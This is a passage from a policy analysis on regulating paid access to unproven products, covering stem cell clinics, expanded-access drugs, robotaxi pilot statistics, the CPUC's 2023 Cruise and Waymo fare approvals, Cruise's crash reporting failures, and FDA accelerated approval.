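Some clinics sell unproven treatments as research. Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler searched the web for American businesses that advertised stem cell treatments. *Selling Stem Cells in the USA* (2016) counted 351 businesses with 570 clinics. When Turner searched again for *The American Stem Cell Sell in 2021*, he found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics, though a more thorough search may explain part of the increase. Many of these businesses did not claim to be doing research, but Turner has also found companies that registered studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public database, and charged patients to take part.

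A ClinicalTrials.gov listing does not mean that the FDA has reviewed the study, though a patient could easily assume so. In 2017 Ajay Kuriyan and colleagues described three women who lost much of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. Each had paid $5,000, and two had found the treatment through a listing on the site. These cases show that presenting a dangerous treatment as research can lead people to accept it, but three cases are too few to show how often such harm occurs.

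Most of these clinics never asked the FDA for permission to charge, because they argued that a patient's own cells fell outside drug law. Tesla similarly argues that its supervised software falls outside the autonomous vehicle rules. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected the clinics' argument in a case against a Florida company. A price limit doesn't restrain sellers who stay outside the scheme, so a regulator also needs to enforce the requirement to have an operating permission.

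Ambrosia, a Californian company, charged participants $8,000 to join a study of blood plasma from young donors. The study had no control group, so it could not have shown reliably whether the plasma worked. The company stopped the treatments in 2019, after the FDA warned consumers about them. The FDA's rule for trials would not have allowed charging for such a study, because a sponsor can charge only for a trial that produces data essential for approval.

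Long-running programmes inside the system are harder to judge. Since 1997 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome have been able to pay for Ampligen, an unapproved drug, through an expanded access programme. The FDA declined to approve the drug in 2009 and again in 2013, but the programme was still running more than 20 years after it began. Patients with no approved treatment may well have been glad of it, and the company could charge only enough to cover its costs, so it had little financial reason to prolong the programme. Even so, a requirement for "adequate progress" means little if that progress can take decades. A rule could allow a fixed number of renewals, after which the firm would have to supply existing patients free or get special permission to continue.

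The Burzynski Clinic in Houston illustrates the gap between charging for a drug and charging for care. From the 1990s it ran dozens of trials of antineoplastons, a cancer treatment the FDA has never approved, while patients paid the clinic substantial fees for the related care. A regulator could close this gap by requiring permission for any payment from patients to the sponsor or its affiliates in connection with the product.

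The main defence of charging is that small companies would otherwise supply nothing. This argument is plausible, and the FDA accepted it when the agency began to consider a sponsor's resources. But the FDA's records in 2009 showed that companies and government agencies too large to count as small businesses submitted about 92% of large treatment programmes. Small companies may not have needed such programmes, or may have been unable to afford them even with cost recovery.

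One company's experience supports the second explanation. In June 2018 BrainStorm, a small company developing a cell therapy for the nerve disease ALS, considered offering it under the new Right to Try Act but decided not to because it had no way to fund treatment for patients who could not pay. Insurers do not have to cover unapproved drugs, so permission to charge is of little use to a company whose patients cannot afford even the direct cost.

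The FDA hopes companies that charge for a drug will also help patients who cannot pay, but it says it has no power to require this. It also offers grants for clinical research on rare diseases, which were worth up to $350,000 a year for four years when it wrote the 2009 rule. A company that is short of money can use such a grant to pay for the trial itself, which usually costs much more than the drug. The company cannot include the cost of the trial in the price it charges patients.

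## Setting the evidence that the unpaid stage must produce

A regulator that wants evidence from an unpaid stage must decide how many miles, patients or tasks are enough. The regulator can calculate this number before the stage begins, and it depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has a true crash rate of r per mile and drives n miles. If crashes occur independently and the rate stays constant, the chance that the fleet has no crashes is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

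e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. After 60 operations without a particular complication, the true risk could still be 5%.

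California's free pilots had covered about 600,000 miles when the CPUC decided to allow fares in 2020. Even if the cars had never crashed, the upper limit on their crash rate would have been 5 per million miles, which is higher than the rate for human drivers. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or about 1.9 per million miles.

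That comparison is slightly unfair to the fleet, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its vehicles is involved, so the human figure should also count vehicles. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists 10.9 million vehicles in the same crashes, or 3.3 per million miles. The pilots still fall short, because a fleet of average human drivers would have about a 14% chance of covering 600,000 miles without a crash. The company would need about 900,000 crash-free miles to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

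### Why deaths need so many miles

The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

The table shows the same calculation for four outcomes and two fleet sizes, assuming each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year. The fleet sizes are the 50 vehicles that NHTSA first allowed Zoox and the 2,500 that it now allows each year.

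| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time for 50 vehicles | Time for 2,500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 3.3 per million miles | 0.9 million | 4 months | 3 days |
| Vehicle in an injury crash | 0.93 per million miles | 3.2 million | 15 months | 9 days |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 1.7 per 100 million miles | 178 million | 71 years | 17 months |
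| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million | 109 years | 26 months |

For a fleet, counting vehicles in fatal crashes is a better match than counting deaths, but either measure takes more driving than a small firm could do. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about six years after it opened its driverless service to the public. If free service cost a firm just $1 a mile, 273 million miles would cost $273 million, far more than the $100 million that the product in the earlier illustration could earn.

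The required mileage also depends on which death rate is used as the benchmark. The 2023 national rate of 1.26 would have required only 238 million miles, so a firm that started then would have seen its target rise by 35 million miles in two years. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island, which would require about 640 million miles, to 1.59 in New Mexico, which would require about 190 million.

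Even a very safe firm could fail a test that allowed no deaths. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance.

Evidence about deaths requires a large fleet, but few firms would pay for one without fares, and it would expose many people to a product whose safety is still uncertain. The most practical approach is to judge the unpaid stage on injuries and assess deaths in a later, capped paid stage. By August 2026, Zoox's purpose-built vehicles had driven more than 3 million miles, roughly enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with the national rate if they had been in no such crashes.

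In a test based on injuries, the regulator can also allow for bad luck by permitting a few injury crashes and requiring more miles. A firm no safer than average still has only a 5% chance of passing, but a safer firm has a better chance than it would if no injury crashes were permitted.

| Injury crashes allowed | Miles required | Chance of passing at half the human rate | Chance of passing at a fifth of the human rate |
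|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 5.1 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.7 million | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 8.3 million | 46% | 93% |

Allowing two injury crashes looks like a reasonable compromise. The test would take 50 vehicles about 32 months, or 200 vehicles about eight, and most firms whose vehicles are much safer than human drivers would pass.

However, a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because automated vehicles crash in different ways from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of automated vehicles with a national sample of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles usually hit the automated one. These differences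 are mostly reassuring, but they mean that a regulator cannot apply the human ratio of injuries to deaths to robotaxis.

A regulator can also shorten the test by counting evidence from elsewhere. Bayesian methods start with a prior, an estimate based on existing knowledge, and update it as results arrive. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends them over the rule of three, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations. In the simplest case, the earlier evidence counts as extra miles. If a regulator decided that a firm's record of no deaths in another state was worth 100 million miles, the firm would need 173 million more miles instead of 273 million.

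The difficulty is deciding how much the earlier record should count. Any firm will argue that its miles elsewhere should count in full, even if it drove them on quieter roads or with older software. A regulator should decide how much to discount those miles before it sees the local results.

### What studies of driverless cars have found

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways.

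Federal rules at the time required companies to report even trivial contact, but people often don't tell the police about minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 automated-vehicle crashes across all companies, they counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless vehicles accounted for 64 of these.

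Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though Waymo had driven little there.

Even 50 million miles were too few to show whether Waymo has fewer cyclist crashes or fatal crashes than human drivers. It had three reportable crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval for its rate runs from about 60% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers covering the same distance in those areas would have been in only about one. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had roughly a one in three chance of having none.

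Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times as many miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It lets outsiders download the list of crashes behind these figures. A study of insurance records for 25.3 million Waymo miles also found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

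The evidence that Waymo crashes less often than people is strong, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no such adjustment. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise the rate by only about half, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets.

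Both choices are defensible, but a regulator that doesn't pick one also leaves the length of the unpaid stage undecided. A new company in San Francisco would need 2.4 million miles without an injury crash to match the IIHS figure, and 450,000 to match Waymo's.

The definition of a crash can mislead in the other direction. The CPUC now collects collision counts, and Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The CPUC counts any contact, however slight, while the national figure of 3.3 includes only crashes reported to the police, so it would be misleading to compare the two and conclude that Waymo is almost twice as dangerous as a human driver.

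None of these studies can give a crash rate for a company in its unpaid stage. Cruise's driverless vehicles had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but only Waymo published enough mileage for the researchers to calculate a rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Jang compared types of crash instead, which needs no mileage and can include every company, but cannot show whether a company crashes more or less often than people do.

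### Whether free use resembles paid use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a company that was already charging for rides. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, 34.4 million of them in 2024, when it had paid service in both cities. At least two-thirds of the IIHS mileage therefore came from a commercial fleet.

By Hubbard's count, 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. On those miles, the cars were driving to pickups, waiting for work or possibly preparing for new areas. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a separate rate for occupied cars because Waymo's published mileage did not separate miles with riders from miles without them.

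Empty cars make a fleet look safer because there is nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the reportable crashes had no occupants. In one comparison, Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. A firm could therefore lower its injury rate in an unpaid stage just by driving more empty miles. Fewer injuries still benefit the public, but a regulator deciding whether a firm may charge passengers needs to know how safe those passengers are.

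There seems to be no published comparison of who used a robotaxi service, when and where, before and after fares began. The CPUC and the robotaxi companies agreed in 2020 that free and paid rides differ, but neither gave measurements to support this. The pilot reports could not have shown whether they differ, because the CPUC asked for pickup and drop-off areas only from companies in the deployment programmes.

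A regulator can account for differences between unpaid and paid trips by recording the conditions of each mile. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million miles on slow streets and 3 on faster roads. If 80% of its unpaid miles are on slow streets, its overall rate is 1.4. If paying customers want trips split equally between the two, the rate rises to 2.0, although the cars drive no worse. With separate figures for each type of road, the regulator could have predicted the increase.

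The same figures would also show where evidence is missing. If the fleet drove 3 million unpaid miles, only 600,000 of them would be on faster roads, and even with no crashes there, the upper limit on the crash rate would be 5 per million miles. The regulator could then ask for more miles on those roads instead of extending the whole stage.

Speed is a sensible place to start. In the IIHS data, 18% of automated vehicles' crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less were serious enough to count as possibly reportable, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on the slowest roads, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Time of day, weather and pickup area also matter.

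Paid service also changes over time, so one comparison at the end of the unpaid stage would not be enough. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its average passenger trip in California rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, though a larger service area and airport trips may also have contributed.

### Evidence from patients treated before approval

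Expanded access gives drug regulators a similar chance to learn from early use, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Patients enter these programmes only after exhausting approved treatments, as *Applying real-world data from expanded-access (“compassionate use”) patients to drug development* explains. They are often sicker than trial patients, so the benefits and side effects may differ.

The rule of three still works for harms that would be surprising in these patients. If 300 people take a drug and none suffers a particular rare reaction, the risk is probably below 1%. A count is much less useful for harms that the disease can also cause. Suppose 20% of the 300 patients would go into hospital within a year without the drug, and the drug raises the risk to 23%. The expected number rises from 60 to 69, but chance alone often moves such a total by seven or more. Without a control group,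 the regulator does not know that the underlying risk is exactly 20%, and it would struggle to detect the harm even if it did.

A robotaxi regulator can compare the vehicles with human drivers on the same streets, though the comparison is imperfect. The closest equivalent in medicine is a group of similar patients who did not get the drug, which expanded access rarely provides. Expanded access records are most useful when a disease follows a predictable course, because doctors can then say with some confidence what would have happened without treatment.

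Under a 2007 European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline, companies may collect safety data from compassionate use, but such programmes cannot replace clinical trials. *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* argues that the guideline still leaves room for these data to supplement trials. The paper finds no evidence that companies run expanded access to avoid trials, and notes that some have refused access requests to protect trial enrolment.

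Regulators use data collected outside clinical trials. *Real-World Evidence in Drug Approvals at the European Medicines Agency* cites a finding by Purpura and colleagues that 31% of FDA approvals between 2019 and 2021 included data from routine clinical use. That figure is a poor guide to the value of expanded access, because it covers a much broader category of data and an application can include such data without depending on them.

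If a very ill patient dies during expanded access, the FDA may need to work out whether the drug or the disease was responsible, which is difficult without a control group. A company that fears delay therefore has a reason to keep its programme small. When there is too little of a drug for everyone who qualifies, the company could choose patients by lottery and also follow those who are not selected. This would create a fair comparison group without reducing the number of people treated.

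### A checklist for the unpaid stage

A regulator should settle the following six points before the first free ride or treatment. The examples come from robotaxis, where the records are best. Researchers have published the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, a detailed set of standards for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. It is on its way to becoming an international standard.

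1. Which outcomes count? The rule should name harms that are common enough to measure and that the firm's own habits do not affect, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Towing is a bad choice. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle left by tow truck and 159 in which the other vehicle did, because operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

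2. What is the denominator? The firm should report its miles every month by place, type of road, software version, and whether a safety driver or passenger was on board. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory monthly reports by location and type of operation. Software matters because the rule of three assumes a constant crash rate, and one bad update can raise the risk in every vehicle at once.

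3. Who is the comparison group? The rule should specify the roads, vehicles and years, and any correction for crashes that people don't report. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so matching them is a modest standard. A regulator could instead use professional drivers, since Chen and Shladover have compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

4. Which incidents must the firm report, and how? NHTSA's one-day deadline for Zoox's crashes is a good model. Each crash should have a single record with standard codes for damage and injury, and the firm should not be able to black out the whole description. The IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin. IIHS president David Harkey said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" for continuous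 monitoring of a large expansion.

5. Can the regulator check the data without relying on the firm? Operators write the crash descriptions in the federal records, and their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to read them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model reached that conclusion from the description in only seven. The regulator needs video, vehicle logs and police reports, and it needs them before it decides on fares, unlike the CPUC, which lacked important data when it voted in 2023.

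6. When does the stage end? The rule should state the miles required, the number of injuries allowed and a maximum duration. It should count every mile from a fixed starting date. If a firm could start again after each crash, a fleet no safer than average would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, instead of 5% on one. The rule also needs a point at which the firm must stop. Average human drivers would be in about three injury crashes over 3 million miles, and would have only about a 2% chance of reaching seven. A regulator could therefore suspend any fleet that had its seventh injury crash before completing that distance.

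## Deciding when to allow charging, and keeping control afterwards

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies were already carrying the public there, and the CPUC's announcement (2023) set out what each was allowed to do before the vote.

| Type of ride in San Francisco | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
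|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, with a safety driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Free, with no driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Paid, with no driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, all hours |

Cruise's 2022 permit for paid driverless rides covered 30 cars. Three days before the vote, Cruise said it was running 300 cars at night and 100 by day, according to Courthouse News, so it was probably earning nothing from most of them. With General Motors (GM) as its owner, Cruise had built a large fleet despite the limits on fares. The commissioners did not limit the size of either company's fleet.

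### What the CPUC knew when it voted

San Francisco objected mainly to cars that stopped where they shouldn't. Between 29 May 2022 and the end of that year, people called 911 about 92 separate unplanned stops, most of them by Cruise's cars, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request. In *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the city counted almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023. Its firefighters had written 55 reports of cars that blocked fire stations, drove into emergency scenes or came too close to crews and hoses.

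Waymo told the CPUC that it had sent staff to retrieve a stopped car 58 times, which took 10 minutes on average. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute, and said it was not her department's job to "babysit" the companies' vehicles.

The rate of trouble per mile is hard to work out from these counts. The companies did not have to report or track blocked streets, so the city relied on complaints. San Francisco admitted that it could not tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints because its cars drove better or because they drove less. The city had repeatedly asked the companies how many cars they had on its streets, but they did not answer until the meeting three days before the vote.

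Some information existed but was not public. The companies claimed confidentiality for parts of their quarterly reports, and the CPUC had not yet ruled on those claims. In 2021 the DMV had invited Waymo to seek a court order to stop the DMV from releasing full crash reports, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

San Francisco estimated injury crash rates from the data it could get and concluded that Cruise's and Waymo's rates appeared to be higher than human drivers'. The CPUC rejected the estimate because it was based on only about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo, and because it compared city driving with a national average. The CPUC also pointed out that in several of the crashes, another vehicle had rear-ended the robotaxi.

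The CPUC was right that the two companies had driven too few miles for the city to prove its case. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 3.2 million miles without an injury crash to show that it is no worse than average, and the companies together had driven fewer than that. But the CPUC used the same limited data to conclude that both companies had "a good safety record". Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, was more careful and said the CPUC did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

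The CPUC also wrote that none of the five collisions under Cruise's paid driverless permit had caused an injury. Its own appendix describes a June 2022 collision between a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota, after which people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. Cruise was probably running that car under its free pilot permit. If so, the CPUC's count left out a crash from the stage that was supposed to supply the evidence.

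### Why it approved, and who was pressing it

The CPUC let both companies charge mainly because they had met its 2020 requirements, which set no minimum safety performance. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) concluded that Waymo had submitted a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan, and that the DMV was responsible for how the cars drove. The CPUC treated San Francisco's protest as a comment because its rules do not allow protests based purely on policy objections.

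San Francisco had asked the CPUC to settle new reporting rules before making either decision, or else to limit the number of cars and keep them out of downtown at busy times. The CPUC acknowledged that it was "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown" as fleets grew, and that its data might be insufficient, but it approved both requests and promised to improve the rules later.

Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support, and Cruise's drew 39. They came from chambers of commerce, technology groups, politicians and charities, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Francisco, Los Angeles's transportation department and the California Transit Association were opposed, as was Santa Monica later. The number of letters is weak evidence of public opinion, since a company can ask friendly organisations to write.

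Disability groups disagreed. The National Federation of the Blind of California wanted more driverless service because blind people can use it alone. The vice chair of San Francisco's paratransit council said the cars did not comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act, and other groups complained that Waymo did not have to offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Unions were also divided. A local electricians' union supported Cruise in 2023, but service workers' unions have since opposed Waymo and filed a complaint against it at the CPUC in March 2026. In October 2026, ride-hailing drivers and public employees rallied outside the CPUC to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

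Cruise also needed the money, as it had lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023 and was forecasting $1 billion in revenue for 2025. Opponents at the August meeting objected to Reynolds voting because he had been a lawyer for Cruise in 2021. Reynolds said enough time had passed. Even if he was legally correct, a regulator that wants the public to trust a close decision would do better to require a longer gap between working for a company and voting on its permits.

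The letters of support also weaken the argument that a regulator can refuse a firm more easily before it has income. When the letters arrived, Waymo had never charged for a driverless ride in San Francisco, but its free service and the promise of a larger one had already led dozens of organisations to support its expansion.

The city asked the CPUC to suspend its decision, arguing that unlimited expansion would cause serious harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) questioned why fares by themselves would cause an expansion, since both companies could already run free driverless cars all over the city. They probably would, because fares offset the losses that discourage growth. It is hard to imagine Waymo reaching tens of thousands of trips a day in California without them.

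### What happened to Cruise

Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The CPUC had declined to set this kind of limit, but Cruise agreed to the DMV's request.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

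The DMV said that Cruise did not tell it about the dragging and showed it a video that ended too early. The DMV said it learned the rest from another agency. CPUC analyst Bezawit Dilgassa stated that the CPUC received the full video on 19 October, and only because it had asked Cruise for data. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, less than 11 weeks after the vote.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the firm found no intentional deception and partly blamed poor internet connections that interrupted the video when Cruise played it to officials. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not mention GM's internal discussions. Smith added that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, due 30 days after the crash.

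In November 2024, the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a settlement in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record about the crash to influence its investigation. The admission made the internet explanation harder to accept, because a bad video connection cannot explain omissions from a written report.

| Date | Consequence for Cruise | Sum |
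|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends its driverless permits | |
| By June 2024 | Cruise settles with the injured pedestrian | $8 million |
| June 2024 | The CPUC imposes its maximum penalty | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a penalty and a consent order | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |
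| December 2024 | GM stops funding its robotaxis | |

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, equal to about eight hours of Cruise's losses in early 2023. The suspension hurt far more because it stopped the business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up. The crash was probably not the only reason, since GM also cited the cost of growing in a crowded market.

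### What happened to Waymo

On 14 January 2025 a state appeal court ruled against San Francisco's challenge to Waymo's permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). Three justices rejected the city's crash rate because it was extrapolated from limited data and ignored differences between road types, much as the CPUC had argued. The court had to decide only whether the CPUC had acted within its powers, not whether its requirements were good enough.

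Waymo kept expanding, and its August 2026 approval added Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The later crash studies suggest that the CPUC was right to let Waymo charge, though it could not have known this from the data it had in 2023.

### Separating a bad gate from bad reporting

Cruise and Waymo passed the same gate on the same day. Within 16 months Cruise had abandoned robotaxis, while Waymo went on to dominate the market. Two companies are too few to measure how well a gate works, but their histories help show what the gate could and could not have prevented.

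Refusing Cruise permission to charge fares would not, by itself, have kept its car off the road on 2 October, because Cruise could already run it at that hour without charging. A smaller fleet would have made such a crash less likely, but that is a reason to cap fleet size, not to refuse permission to charge.

A longer unpaid stage probably wouldn't have revealed the fault either. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the city's figure of 790,000 miles in six months, Cruise would have needed 6 to 63 years to drive that far. A track test with a dummy trapped under the car could have found the problem much sooner, which is a reason to require such tests before public use.

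The gate failed to distinguish between the two companies. Most of the 911 calls about unplanned stops concerned Cruise, yet the CPUC gave both companies the same permission because both had submitted the right documents. If the CPUC had spent the unpaid stage collecting data on blocked streets and emergency incidents per mile, it could have approved only one company. It might equally have found that the companies performed alike once it adjusted for mileage.

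Cruise could have concealed information from regulators just as easily during the unpaid stage, when firms also have a reason to hide faults. The regulators caught Cruise because several agencies had received different accounts and could compare them. A rule should require firms to send identical copies of complete video and vehicle logs to every agency with power over the permit within a few days of any injury. The penalty for withholding them also has to grow with the firm's revenue, since few companies would change their plans to avoid a $7,500 daily fine.

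### Revenue before the evidence is complete: accelerated approval

The United States deliberately lets companies earn revenue from some drugs before they confirm that the drugs help patients. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then charge whatever buyers will pay, but it must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

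The inspector general of the US health department checked on these trials in September 2022. The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date. A few were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

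Late trials make up a third of the unfinished ones but affect only about one in eight of all accelerated approvals, so most companies had not missed their deadlines at the time of the count. A late trial also doesn't prove that the company was stalling, because a drug on sale can draw patients away from trials, just as expanded access can. But a regulator that allows sales first should expect late trials, whether or not companies are trying to finish them.

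Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long sales can continue after bad results. The FDA approved it in 2011, but a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, but the maker objected and kept selling the drug until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, two and a half years later.

In December 2022 the U.S. Congress gave the FDA more control. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every six months instead of every year. Congress also created a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval and made it illegal to neglect a required trial.

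The FDA has used both main powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was low enrollment in its confirmatory trials. This revenue gate depends on the trials' progress, and it works while the company still needs approval to sell the drug.

In February 2024 the FDA used the quicker procedure for the first time, to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The process took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena. But the maker had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so the case does not show how fast the FDA could remove a drug that was still earning money.

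### When the payer holds back revenue: Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials had produced conflicting results, and none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the more favourable trial was adequate evidence. The FDA relied instead on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year.

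The FDA had allowed Aduhelm to be sold, but Medicare controlled most of the potential revenue because most people with Alzheimer's are old enough to be covered by it. In April 2022 Medicare created a separate revenue gate by deciding to pay for Aduhelm, and for other amyloid drugs with accelerated approval, only when patients received them in approved randomised trials. If better evidence later led to full approval for one of these drugs, Medicare would pay for it more widely, as long as doctors supplied data on their patients.

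Patient groups and drug companies argued that Medicare was second-guessing the FDA and denying treatment to people who lived far from a research hospital. But the FDA's legal test is whether a drug is safe and effective, while Medicare's is whether paying for it is reasonable and necessary.

Medicare's decision protected public money but did not produce the missing evidence. Aduhelm earned only about $3 million in 2021 because many hospitals and insurers were already reluctant to use or cover it. Biogen looked for partners or outside funding, found none, and announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue both the drug and its confirmatory trial. This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on operating losses.

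Leqembi, a similar drug from Eisai and Biogen, had a better outcome. It received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a trial of about 1,800 people. Medicare broadened its coverage of the drug on the day of full approval. Medicare's rule did not prompt the trial, which began in 2019, but it rewarded the company for having the trial almost finished before sales began.

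### Controls that remain after charging begins

Once a firm is earning revenue, a regulator can no longer use permission to start charging as an incentive. It can still make later revenue depend on good behaviour, but the tools for doing this have different weaknesses.

| Tool | Example | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet cap | Cruise's reduction in August 2023 | Limits the damage from a fault shared by every car | Does nothing to make each car safer |
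| Expiry date | Zoox's federal exemption, which ends in 2028 | Makes the firm show why it should continue | Customers may depend on the service by then |
| Suspension | Cruise in 2023, Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 | Stops a known danger quickly | The regulator has to learn of the danger first |
| Repayment | French rebates on early drug sales | Takes away the profit from delay | Someone has to hold or recover the money |
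| New data duties | The CPUC's 2024 reporting rules | Reveals problems before a serious injury | Has no effect unless the regulator acts on the data |

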